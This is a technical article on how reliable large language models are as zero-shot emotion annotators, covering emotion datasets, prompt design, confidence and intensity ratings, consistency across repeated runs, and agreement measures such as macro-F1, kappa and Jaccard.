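# Large language models as zero-shot emotion annotators: reliability, and what their confidence and intensity scores can check

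## Emotion labels and what it means for an annotator to be reliable

Emotion annotation means reading a text and labeling the emotion it carries. Researchers use these labels to train and test software that detects emotion, and to study how people write about their lives. People used to do all of this annotation, but researchers now often give it to a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. They send the model a text, an instruction and a list of emotions, called the label set, and use its answer as the label. The annotation is zero-shot if the model gets no worked examples and no training on the task. To score the model, researchers compare its answer with a reference label, which is usually the majority vote of several people.

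They take a vote because careful people disagree. One Reddit comment reads, "I'm not even sure what it is, why do people hate it". One reader might choose confusion, since the writer admits to not knowing what the thing is. Another might hear a sincere question and choose curiosity, and a third might hear a complaint about the people who hate it and choose annoyance. None of these readings is a mistake. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) prints the comment with a single label, confusion.

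Such disagreement is called human label variation when it reflects real differences in reading and not only mistakes, and it is normal. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted the same collection of Reddit comments by how far the annotators agreed. All the annotators chose the same emotion for 13.6% of the comments, they agreed in part on 80.0%, and no two of them shared a label for the other 6.3%. A majority vote gives nearly all of these comments a single label, but we cannot tell from the vote alone whether an outvoted annotator was careless or had a reasonable reading.

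### Categories and dimensions

Psychologists have never settled on a list of emotions. Most work on text starts from Paul Ekman, who argued for a few basic emotions with universal signals such as facial expressions. His six are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik's "wheel" has eight, the same six plus anticipation and trust (which he also called acceptance). The wheel grades each emotion by strength, so serenity, joy and ecstasy are one emotion at three intensities, as are annoyance, anger and rage.

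Only one of Ekman's six emotions is clearly positive, so his list has no specific label for gratitude. Demszky and colleagues therefore built a longer list for Reddit comments. They labelled a small sample by hand, let raters in a pilot suggest missing emotions, and tried to avoid labels that overlapped. They ended with 28 labels, made up of 27 emotions, including gratitude, admiration and amusement, and a neutral label. Because the longer list separates annoyance from anger, two readers who agree about the feeling and differ only about its strength count as disagreeing. Demszky and colleagues found that ratings for annoyance and anger were positively correlated, as were those for nervousness and fear.

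The alternative is to rate emotions with numbers instead of categories. Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, arousal how calm or excited, and dominance how much control the person feels. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated, but they differ in dominance. In *EmoBank* (2022, first published in 2017), Buechel and Hahn tested how well valence, arousal and dominance predict category ratings, using news headlines that already had ratings for Ekman's six emotions. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.78 for joy and 0.74 for sadness, where 1 is a perfect match, but at only 0.17 for surprise. Human raters did not agree well about surprise either (0.36), so the low correlation is partly due to the ratings themselves, not only the three dimensions.

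### Whose emotion

"What emotion is this?" can mean what the writer felt, what the text expresses, or what a reader feels, and the right answer depends on which is meant. Buechel and Hahn give the example of the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist probably felt nothing in particular and the sentence expresses no emotion, while Italian and French readers will feel opposite emotions.

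For EmoBank's "writer's perspective" ratings, Buechel and Hahn had crowd workers (people paid small sums online for short tasks) rate the emotion they perceived in the writer. The writers did not rate their own emotions, so the ratings measure what the text expresses, which may differ from what the writer felt.

Evidence is mixed on whether the writer's or the reader's perspective gives cleaner labels, even from the same researchers. In *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, Buechel and Hahn found better annotation quality overall from the writer's perspective, with differences between kinds of text. In EmoBank, the reader's perspective did slightly better. Annotators' ratings correlated better with the average and were more emotional, though they also differed more from the average in absolute terms. The wording of the question may explain some of this, because EmoBank workers had to say what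 an average reader would feel, which is easier to agree on than one's own reaction.

So the purpose of the study is a better reason to pick a perspective than agreement is. Someone studying distress wants the writer's feelings, while someone studying fiction may want the reader's. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark of how readers respond to literary texts, separates evoked emotion from expressed emotion for that reason. The model's instruction has to ask for the same perspective as the reference labels, because a model that reports what a text expresses will seem to make mistakes when researchers score it against what the writer felt.

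### Six datasets

Most of the evidence on language models as emotion annotators comes from a few collections of labelled text.

| Dataset | Texts | Label set | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | About 7,700 accounts of emotional events | 7 emotions | The writers |
| SemEval-2018 Task 1 | About 10,900 English tweets | 11 emotions, any number per tweet | Crowd workers |
| GoEmotions | 58,009 Reddit comments | 27 emotions and neutral, several allowed | 3 or 5 raters per comment |
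| EmoBank | 10,062 English sentences | Valence, arousal and dominance, each from 1 to 5 | 5 crowd workers for each perspective |
| crowd-enVent | 6,600 accounts of emotional events | 12 emotions and "no emotion" | The writers, plus 5 readers each for 1,200 texts |
| CARER | About 664,000 tweets | 8 emotions | Hashtags |

ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, dates from the 1990s. Participants described occasions on which they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame, so the label records what the writer remembers feeling. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) points out that the writers were all college students, some of them not native English speakers, and that the survey did not have readers check the labels.

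SemEval-2018 Task 1 was a public competition with five English subtasks, which included naming emotions and rating their intensity. *PlusEmo2Vec at SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Park, Xu and Fung, 2018) describes an entry in all five. The naming subtask used Plutchik's eight emotions plus love, optimism and pessimism.

For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues employed 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, and asked them which emotions the writer of each comment expressed. The raters saw each comment without its thread, and *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis in which more labels fit these comments when the context was missing. The instructions also told raters to choose neutral if they were not certain of any emotion. A neutral label can therefore mean either that the comment expresses no emotion or that the rater could not tell, which makes it a poor guide to how certain the rater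 was. Studies often keep only the comments on which at least two raters agreed on a label, as *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) describes. This keeps 94% of the comments and drops the hardest 6%.

EmoBank draws on headlines, blogs, essays, fiction, letters, newspapers and travel guides. Its final scores are averages of individual ratings, so a sentence that workers rate in opposite directions can end up with the same score as one they all rate as neutral.

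Crowd-enVent is the collection that best separates what writers felt from what readers thought they felt. Troiano and colleagues gave each writer an emotion and had them complete a sentence such as "I felt anger when...". They then masked the emotion words in 1,200 of the texts and asked five readers per text to infer the writer's emotion. Writers and readers also rated the event on 21 aspects, such as how sudden it was and who was responsible for it. Psychologists call these evaluations appraisals.

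Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018) labelled the tweets in *CARER* without human annotators. They collected tweets using 339 hashtags and used the hashtag at the end of each tweet to assign its emotion label: #depressed or #grief for sadness, #mad for anger, #strange for surprise. They withheld the hashtags from their software. "Got thee worst sleep ever" is labelled anger, so a person who answered sadness would be marked wrong. *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024) describes another version with six labels, which are anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise. Love is not among the original eight. A model's score on CARER measures how well it guesses hashtags, which have some relation to emotion. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model reads emotion worse than people do.

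### Reliability and validity

An annotator is reliable if it gives the same text the same answer each time, and valid if that answer is right. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025) tested the two separately in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*. They first ran GPT-4 five times on 108 crowd-enVent texts to see whether its appraisal ratings repeated, then compared its ratings with the writers' own. Testing reliability first makes sense because an annotator that gives different answers to the same text cannot be right every time, though a consistent annotator can still be wrong.

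In Crowd-enVent, one writer described a moment of pride by writing about having put together a funeral service for an aunt. All five readers answered sadness because they focused on the funeral, while the writer was thinking of the work of arranging it. The readers agreed perfectly by any measure, but they all missed what the writer felt.

Troiano and colleagues list 210 texts where all five readers agreed with the writer and 52 where all five agreed on a different emotion, which would make a unanimous panel wrong about one time in five. Some of those misses are slight. One writer reported joy at finally mastering a song on the guitar where the readers chose pride, and both seem fair. Over all the texts, a reader matched the writer about 50% of the time and matched another reader 52% of the time. Random guessing among the thirteen labels would match the writer about 8% of the time, so the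 readers inferred a great deal from the texts. But a model that matched the writers' labels on half of these texts would do as well as a typical person.

The gap between agreement and accuracy can be much wider. Troiano and colleagues recount an older study, reported by Ekman, in which Japanese and American observers judged emotions from pictures of faces. The observers agreed with one another at rates of 0.79 and 0.86, but their accuracy in judging what the people in the pictures had felt was 0.57 and 0.62, where chance was 0.50.

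Repetition is even weaker evidence when it comes from a model. Unlike five human readers, who bring different life experiences to a text, five runs of one model share the same training and instruction, so whatever causes an error in one run will probably cause errors in the others.

### Confidence and intensity

Researchers often ask an annotator, human or model, for two numbers besides the label. The intensity score rates how strong the emotion in the text is, and stated confidence rates how sure the annotator is of the label. Either can be high while the other is low. "This is mildly annoying" expresses a weak emotion that is easy to identify. In crowd-enVent, a writer reported that her waters had broken early in pregnancy. Her emotion was plainly strong but hard to identify, and the readers all labelled it fear when she had felt anger.

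In practice people tend to conflate confidence and intensity. In *Emotion Ratings* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2021), three students judged whether each of 700 sentences was emotional or neutral. They rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and, for the emotional sentences, the intensity as well. On the 304 sentences that all three called emotional, the correlations between each student's two ratings were substantial but well below 1, at 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64. All three gave "I can't believe that you saved my life" the top score for both. They were just as certain about a polite remark on someone's interesting life, but gave it the lowest intensity. The highest intensity never occurred with the lowest confidence, partly because the students only had to decide whether a sentence was emotional, and a strong emotion is hard to miss. If they had needed to name the emotion, cases like the early labour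 might have received this combination.

Troiano and colleagues then changed every "emotional" verdict to neutral unless the student had been fully confident. The number of sentences with complete agreement rose from 392 to 486, but the number that all three students called emotional fell from 304 to 56, so much of the extra agreement came from these changes to neutral. A similar filter on intensity left only 7 sentences that all three called emotional. They also raise the possibility that software trained to predict intensity from human ratings is learning how sure people were. The same may be true of a language model that returns confidence and intensity scores in one answer.

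### Why researchers turned to models

The most obvious reason is cost. EmoBank cost $1,578, or about 1.5 cents for each worker's rating of a sentence. Inoshita and colleagues collected 640,000 answers from four small models for about $400, or about 0.06 cents each. Ruder and colleagues write that human labelling can become "prohibitively expensive" for collections the size of a social network.

Crowd workers also vary in reliability. Buechel and Hahn discarded about 10% of their ratings because too many workers had given the lowest score on all three scales, which they attributed mainly to fraud. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of four crowdsourcing platforms in which roughly half the participants failed at least one attention check, with 72.9% failing on the worst platform. Long label sets may reduce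 reliability further by tiring people out. Models can leave some texts unlabelled. GPT-4's content policy blocked between 2.6% and 4.5% of the texts in Niu and colleagues' three datasets, so they had to exclude them.

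## Writing the prompt and checking that the answers repeat

A prompt is the instruction that researchers send to a model along with the text. Most prompts for emotion annotation give the model the same task as the human annotators who supplied the reference labels, but researchers still have many choices to make. Niu and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-4 to annotate the SemEval tweets, and Ruder and colleagues wrote another for GPT-4 to annotate the accounts of emotional events in crowd-enVent. In *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) wrote a third for EmoScene, their set of 4,731 short scenes about named characters. GPT-4o wrote the scenes, three English instructors labelled them, and seven open models (models that anyone can download and run) then annotated them zero-shot.

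| | SemEval tweets | Crowd-enVent accounts | EmoScene scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose emotion | The writer's, as expressed | The writer's, by implication | The named character's |
| Labels | 11 emotions, several allowed | 13 options, exactly one | 8 emotions, one yes/no question each |
| No emotion | Reply "neutral" | Choose "no emotion" | Answer no eight times |
| Reasoning first | No | No | Yes |
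| Confidence | Select only if "reasonably confident" | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, with a description of each number |
| Intensity | Not requested | 1 to 5 | Not requested |
| Output | List with commas | Bare values in a fixed order | Reasoning, then confidence and answer in tags |

Only Ruder and colleagues asked for a label, a confidence rating and an intensity rating in one answer. They took their questions from the crowd-enVent questionnaire for human readers and used a 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4o wrote the scenes for EmoScene but did not label them, so none of these studies tests its confidence or intensity ratings.

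### The question and the list of labels

Niu and colleagues specify whose emotion they want by asking for "all the emotions expressed by the writer of the text". Ruder and colleagues only imply it. They describe the texts as people's accounts of events that set off an emotional reaction, then ask for one emotion from the list. GPT-4 probably took this to mean the writer's emotion, but an account of a quarrel involves at least two angry people, and a few more words in the prompt would specify which one to label. Kotaprolu and colleagues name the character but set two standards in the same prompt. They ask whether the character "might feel" the emotion, then define yes as meaning that the character does feel it, which is a much stronger claim.

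Inoshita and colleagues changed the prompt's perspective to suit the dataset. They asked which emotions the text expresses when collecting labels, but asked about "how the text makes you feel as a reader" for the EmoBank ratings. Asking about an average reader, as EmoBank did, would have matched the workers' task better and avoided the question of whether a model feels anything.

Researchers normally have to give the model the same label set that the reference labels use, so that they can score its answers. Without reference labels, they can choose more freely between a long list, which allows more exact answers, and a short one, which has fewer near-synonyms for the model to confuse.

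The order of the list may matter too. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 texts in all, including emotion in the CARER tweets. On the tasks with more than two or so options, the correct answer came first about 29% of the time, and all 19 models chose the first option less often than that (21% at the lowest). Some of this gap may be ordinary error on labels that happened to come first. But if anger comes first in the list for every text, researchers cannot tell whether a model tends to skip the first option or tends to skip anger. Shuffling the list for each text lets them separate the two.

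### One label or several

A single label is easy to score and makes it clear what a confidence rating refers to, but it forces a choice when a text expresses both joy and love. SemEval and GoEmotions allow several labels for that reason. The obvious way to get several labels from a model is to ask for a list.

*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) studies how the open model Llama 3 produces such lists. Before writing each label, the model assigns a token probability to every candidate, and these probabilities add up to 100%. That suits a question with one right answer, but not a tweet that expresses both joy and love, because any probability assigned to joy is unavailable for love.

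The larger and further-trained versions of Llama 3 put nearly all the probability on one label, wrote it, and then put nearly all of it on another. If the first set of probabilities ranked the emotions sensibly, the second most probable label should usually have come next. It did not come next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval, depending on the version, and in 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions (with the emotions merged into seven groups). In those cases, it usually never appeared. The probabilities also looked similar whether the model was about to stop or add another label.

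So the token probability of a label in a list is a poor measure of the model's confidence in that label. The order of the list is more useful, since the first label was more accurate on average than the second. Ma and colleagues put ten worked examples in each prompt, so their results are not zero-shot. The number of labels the model gave depended heavily on those examples, and it gave several labels more often when more of the examples had several. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so its wording has to set the number of labels, and "all the emotions" and "the main emotions" may well give lists of different lengths.

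The alternative is to ask about each emotion separately. *JNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) describes both a prompt for listing the emotions a sentence expresses and a prompt for judging one emotion, such as whether "I could not unbend my knees" expresses anger. Separate questions keep one label from influencing the next, and each answer can have its own confidence score. But they require eight requests per text for EmoScene and 28 for GoEmotions.

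Separate yes/no answers for each emotion can also form combinations that human annotators rarely choose. Kotaprolu and colleagues corrected for this with statistics on which emotions occur together, and the share of correct answers rose from 79.9% to 82.1%. They used the same labels to calculate these statistics, tune the strength of the correction and score the answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on new texts.

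A prompt also needs a neutral option for texts without emotion. EmoScene's annotators found none of the eight emotions in 8.3% of the scenes, and a model without a neutral option would have to assign one anyway. However, the model may also choose neutral for difficult texts, as the human raters of GoEmotions did. If the prompt also asks for confidence, researchers can reserve neutral for texts that express no emotion and use the confidence score to record uncertainty.

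### Persona, reasoning and format

All three prompts begin by giving the model a persona. Niu and colleagues use an "emotionally-intelligent and empathetic agent", and Ruder and colleagues use an expert in human psychology. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a persona helped. Neither Ruder and colleagues nor Kotaprolu and colleagues compared their prompt with a version that had no persona, so its effect is hard to judge. An "empathetic" persona might even lead the model to report more emotion in a flat text than a neutral persona would.

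There is better evidence on whether to ask the model for reasoning. Kotaprolu and colleagues tested two versions of their prompt. One asked for step-by-step reasoning and a confidence rating before the answer, and the other asked for the answer alone. They scored both with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives rare and common emotions equal weight. The seven models averaged 46.1 with reasoning and 47.3 without, and five of the seven did better without it. The longer version added both reasoning and a confidence rating, so either could have caused the difference. Reasoning does let a researcher read why the model went wrong, which may justify using it on a small test sample even if it isn't worthwhile on the full collection.

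These seven models reason only when prompted to. Many 2026 models reason by default, so researchers now use a setting to control how much they reason. Ibrahim and Zaki kept reasoning low for the OpenAI and Gemini models. They had to turn it off for Kimi K2.6 and reduce it for GLM 5.3, because both models had used up their token limits on reasoning and returned many empty answers.

The output format can damage results without anyone noticing. Ruder and colleagues asked for bare values in a fixed order: the emotion, the confidence, the intensity and then 21 appraisal ratings. Only position shows which question each value answers, so a single missing or swapped value puts ratings in the wrong place. This may have happened when they added the emotion question. GPT-4's error for the writer's own responsibility rose from 1.03 to 2.26, which is worse than always answering 3, since that can never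 be wrong by more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The errors for situational and other people's responsibility, which come just before and after it in the list, also rose. Swapped values would explain this pattern, but so might a real misreading.

Labeling each value by name avoids the problem. Inoshita and colleagues asked for a JSON object, a standard data format that puts a name before each value, such as "V" for valence. Their prompt included an example with numbers filled in, which shows the format clearly but might also bias the ratings toward those numbers.

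### Where to ask for intensity and confidence

Researchers have to specify what the confidence and intensity scores refer to. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), a study of social media posts, does this well in its questionnaire, which asks for the intensity of each emotion the post's author felt but for confidence only in the choice of the primary emotion. Ruder and colleagues asked how intense "the emotion" was, which is clear enough because their prompt allowed only one. If a prompt allows several emotions, a single intensity rating could refer to any of them.

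The order of the parts of an answer matters because a model writes from left to right, and each part can influence what follows. Ruder and colleagues asked for the label first, so the ratings that follow are about a label the model has already written. In EmoScene, the confidence rating comes after the reasoning but before the answer, so the model rates a prediction it has not yet written. The reasoning will usually have settled the answer by then, but putting the answer before the rating guarantees that it is settled. The JNLP entry uses a separate question for intensity that names the emotion, such as how strongly "Totally creeped me out" expresses fear. This keeps the two scores separate but requires another request.

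Niu and colleagues instead used confidence as a filter, instructing GPT-4 to select only emotions for which it was "reasonably confident". This is simple and may remove weak guesses, but it gives researchers no confidence score to check, and they cannot change the standard later without running everything again.

Kotaprolu and colleagues describe each number on their confidence scale, so that a 3 should mean the same for every scene. But the descriptions are about how much evidence the scene gives for the emotion, and a 1 means that it gives almost no clues. If a scene contains no trace of disgust, the model should answer no with high confidence, yet the scene fits the description of a 1. Most of the correct answers in EmoScene are no, so this may partly explain why some models stated far less confidence than their accuracy justified. Asking for the chance that the answer is correct works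 equally well for yes and no.

A prompt for Reddit comments that follows from these choices might read:

> Which emotion does the writer of this comment most clearly express? Choose one label from this list: curiosity, anger, joy, confusion, neutral, sadness, annoyance, fear. Choose neutral only if the comment expresses no emotion, not because you are unsure. Then rate how strong the expressed emotion is, from 0 (none) to 5 (very strong). Finally, give the chance, from 0 to 100, that most human readers would choose the same label. Reply only with a JSON object with the keys "label", "intensity" and "confidence".
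>
> Comment: "I'm not even sure what it is, why do people hate it"

An answer in the right form, with invented numbers, would be:

> {"label": "confusion", "intensity": 2, "confidence": 55}

The last question refers to most human readers because the reference label is usually a majority vote. For crowd-enVent, where the reference label is the emotion the writer reported, the question should refer to the writer instead.

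### Refusals and invalid answers

Some texts get no usable answer, however good the prompt is. Niu and colleagues dropped the texts that GPT-4's content filter had blocked, up to 4.5% of a dataset. That is reasonable when comparing labels, but the filter blocks content it classes as harmful or sensitive, and such texts probably express more anger, fear and disgust than the rest. A study that dropped them would then underestimate how common those emotions are.

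Ruder and colleagues had no refusals in their test of 108 texts, but on the full set GPT-4 returned emotions outside the list in 24 cases. Some of these, such as anxiety, frustration and embarrassment, are close to emotions on the list (fear, anger and shame), but others, such as jealousy and betrayal, are not. Replacing anxiety with fear by hand keeps the answer usable but makes the label partly the researcher's. GPT-4 also often returned empty or inconsistent answers for short texts, and adding the emotion question made this worse. Short texts were also the least accurate, and errors fell with length until about 400 to 500 characters. About 800 of the 1,200 texts had fewer than 100 characters.

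Newer models still fail in this way, though not often on emotion. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests on 7,977 texts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the fewest invalid answers, 9, and Mistral Medium 3.5 gave the most, 392. Most invalid answers came from the implicit hate speech task, including 368 of Mistral's 392. On the roughly 500 emotion tweets, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest number, 13, and most models had none.

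A model can return a usable label without a usable confidence score. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative confidence score on 55% of texts, which Ibrahim and Zaki interpret as declining to estimate. They kept the labels for those texts when measuring accuracy but excluded them when testing confidence. That is fair, but DeepSeek's confidence results therefore cover fewer than half of its answers.

Researchers can force the model to choose from the list, for example with the structured output setting that many services offer. When Ibrahim and Zaki tried this, accuracy changed by less than a point and a handful of invalid answers still got through. They got no invalid answers in 23,703 requests to decision models, a new type of model that can only return one of the listed options, with a probability for each. A valid answer is not necessarily a better one, because a model that would have written "jealousy"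 now has to pick something else, and the output no longer shows that the list lacked the right word.

Retrying is the other common remedy, and both Niu and colleagues and Ruder and colleagues used it. Retrying is harmless when the fault is a stray comma. When the model keeps failing on the same text, the text is probably unusual, and the failed attempts are worth recording.

### Does asking for confidence change the labels?

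If asking for a confidence score made the labels worse, researchers would have to collect labels and scores separately. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this by running 16 of their models with and without a line asking for confidence from 0 to 100. The three pilot tasks were labeling stance, implicit hate speech and the role of comments in a discussion. Across the 48 comparisons, the median difference in accuracy was 0.2 points, with higher accuracy when the prompt asked for confidence.

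The changes went in both directions, which that median doesn't show. Ignoring sign, the typical change was 1.7 points and the largest was 11.4. Ibrahim and Zaki's text attributes the largest change to Claude Haiku 4.5, but their full results show it for GLM 5.3, on implicit hate speech. Most of the big changes were on that task, which also had the most invalid answers. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded invalid answers from their accuracy figures, so some of the change may come from differences in which texts were counted rather than in how well they were labeled.

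Ruder and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. GPT-4's appraisal ratings had an average error of 1.45 in a single run without a confidence question, and 1.61 over five runs with one. The question was oddly worded ("How confident is the model about chosen ratings?"). The error for how familiar the event was rose from 1.51 to 1.96, while the error for the writer's own control hardly changed. They did not design this comparison to test the confidence question, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

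Neither study tested emotion labels. Asking for confidence probably does little harm in most cases, but it can matter for a particular model and task. Running about a hundred texts with and without the request for confidence, before labelling the rest, would show whether it matters for the model and task at hand.

### Temperature and model versions

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks its words partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, and higher settings make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Kotaprolu and colleagues used 0, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for most of their models, while Ruder and colleagues kept the default of 0.7.

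A temperature of 0 is sensible for the final labels because other researchers can come close to reproducing them. It can't be used to measure sampling consistency, the share of repeated runs that return the same label, because it removes the variation being measured. If a model gave anger only a slightly higher probability than sadness for a text, it would still return anger every time. To find such texts, researchers have to raise the temperature and run the prompt several times.

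No setting can keep the answers the same when the model changes. Companies update and withdraw their models, so a result for GPT-4 or GPT-4o describes one version, and nobody can repeat it after that version is gone. Ibrahim and Zaki compared ChatGPT's published answers from 2023 with those of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 498 emotion tweets. Gemini matched the reference label on 285 tweets and ChatGPT on 230, but Gemini missed 34 that ChatGPT had got right. If a team switched models halfway through a project, such differences would look like a change in the tweets.

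Open models are safer in this respect because researchers can keep a copy, but using one through an online service loses part of that advantage. Ibrahim and Zaki's requests to GLM 5.3 went to 30 different hosting companies, which may not all run it the same way. They recorded the model version and host for every request, and any annotation project can do the same. It also helps to keep a small set of labelled texts and rerun the model on them whenever something changes.

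### Five runs of the same prompt

In Ruder and colleagues' five runs on 108 texts, the average correlation between two runs was 0.87, which is good by common guidelines for psychological tests (above 0.8). The root mean square difference, an average that gives large differences extra weight, was 0.61 on the scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of how pleasant the event was repeated almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Ratings of whether the writer had to pay attention had the lowest correlation, at 0.67, though their difference between runs was close to the average, at 0.65. The likely reason is that GPT-4 gave most events a similar attention rating, which lowers the correlation even when the runs differ by a typical amount.

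The 0.87 applies only to appraisal ratings. Ruder and colleagues did not report how often the emotion label, confidence rating or intensity rating repeated.

They then took the majority vote of five runs for each of the 1,200 texts, and the average error against the writers' own ratings fell from 1.61 to 1.12. Such a large improvement from four extra runs does not fit the differences they measured between runs.

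Suppose that each rating is GPT-4's usual rating for the text plus random noise, and that the noise is independent from one run to the next. The difference between two runs is then √2 times the noise, so a difference of 0.61 means noise of about 0.43. Averaging five runs divides the squared noise by five and leaves the rest of the error as it was:

√(1.61² − 0.43² + 0.43²/5) ≈ 1.56

Averaging would therefore reduce the error to about 1.56. For the error to fall to 1.12, the runs would have had to differ from one another by about 1.83, three times the measured amount.

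A vote is not an average, and it can do better when one run in five is wildly wrong, because it ignores the odd one out. The extra confidence question may also have made the runs less consistent than they were in the test on 108 texts. But if the runs had scattered that widely, the votes would often have tied. GPT-4's votes needed a tiebreak in only 9% of cases, against 22% for human readers. (Using the model's stated confidence to break the ties did not help.)

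The pleasantness ratings are the hardest to explain, because their reported error fell from 1.15 to 0.59 with voting. The runs agreed almost perfectly, so voting should have given nearly the same rating as any single run.

The two figures may measure error in different ways. Ruder and colleagues do not give the formula they used for the votes. If they calculated the error for each text and then averaged, they got the mean absolute error, which is never larger than the root mean square error and usually smaller. For errors that follow a bell curve it is about 80% as large, which alone would turn 1.56 into 1.25. The ratio is lower still when many ratings are exactly right, as they may be for pleasantness. This is a guess, and checking it would require the individual ratings. Until someone does, it is safer to expect voting to reduce the error by a few hundredths of a point than by 30%.

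The same calculation shows why more runs would not help much. On these assumptions, random noise accounts for less than a tenth of GPT-4's squared error. The rest is the same in every run, partly because GPT-4 misreads the texts and partly because the texts leave out things only the writers knew. Five runs can therefore all agree and still be wrong, as the five people who read the account of the aunt's funeral did.

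## Measuring agreement with human labels

Once a model has labelled a test sample, researchers compare its answers with the reference labels. They can choose among several measures, and the same answers can look good on one and poor on another. Suppose that a model and a person each sort 100 comments into neutral and anger:

| | Person: neutral | Person: anger |
|---|---|---|
| Model: neutral | 80 | 5 |
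| Model: anger | 10 | 5 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the reference label. Here it is 85%, which is lower than the 90% a model would reach by answering neutral every time, without finding any anger. Accuracy works best when the labels are about equally common, or when only the total number of errors matters.

### Macro-F1

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare and common labels count equally. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. The model answered anger 15 times and was right 5 times, so its precision for anger is 33%. It found 5 of the 10 angry comments, so its recall is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower number, and here it is 0.40. The F1 score for neutral is 0.91, so macro-F1 is 0.66, or 66 out of 100. The model that always answers neutral gets 0.95 for neutral and 0 for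 anger, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

That makes macro-F1 a good choice when rare emotions matter to the study, but a few texts can decide the result. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, tested models on ten datasets with four emotions each. Two of their test sets had more than 400 Facebook posts each, but one had only one example of fear and the other had two. Fear still counted for a quarter of the score, so a single post could move macro-F1 by as much as 25 points.

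### Kappa and alpha

Two annotators who both answer neutral most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the person labeled 90% of the comments neutral and the model labeled 85% neutral. If they had labeled independently at those rates, both would have chosen neutral on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the comments and anger on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, for 78% agreement by chance. Their observed agreement was 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. This means they achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. The model that always answers neutral has a kappa of 0.

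By one common convention, a kappa of 0.32 is "fair" agreement, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and higher ones are "substantial". In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) consider these names arbitrary. They compare each kappa with the one experts achieve on the same question, which is more informative.

Kappa applies when two annotators each give one label per text. For numerical ratings, such as intensity from 1 to 5, researchers usually use weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Quadratic weights penalize a three-point difference nine times as much as a one-point difference.

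Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, so it suits a collection like GoEmotions, where each of the 82 raters saw only some of the comments. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from everyone's pooled labels. On the 100 comments it gives almost the same result as kappa, 0.32. Alpha can also use a distance between ratings, as weighted kappa does.

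### The Jaccard index

None of these measures, in its basic form, works well for texts with several labels. Niu and colleagues give an example in which the human labels are admiration and joy, and GPT-4's are joy, love and excitement. Exact-match scoring would count this as a complete failure, although both sets include joy. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across both sets, which here is one out of four, or 0.25.

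Low agreement with human labels is less bad than it looks, because people also disagree with each other. When Niu and colleagues had people label 486 Reddit comments, the average Jaccard index between two annotators was 0.29 with a list of 11 emotions and 0.20 with a list of 30. The index treats all mismatches alike, so confusing joy with excitement lowers it as much as confusing joy with grief. If neither annotator chooses any emotion, the index is zero divided by zero, and researchers have to decide in advance whether to count that as agreement.

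### Where models stand

The broadest recent comparison on emotion is one of 18 tasks in Ibrahim and Zaki. They gave 19 language models about 500 CARER tweets and a list of six emotions, then compared the results with published 2023 figures for GPT-4 and for RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that earlier researchers had trained further (fine-tuned) on labelled examples of the task.

| Annotator | Macro-F1 |
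|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7 |
| Median of the 19 models | 47.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa (2023) | 71.6 |

Only five of the 19 models beat GPT-4, and none came close to RoBERTa. With 500 tweets, a score can easily be off by four points in either direction, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-4 may be luck, but Claude Opus 5's lead is too large to be explained that way.

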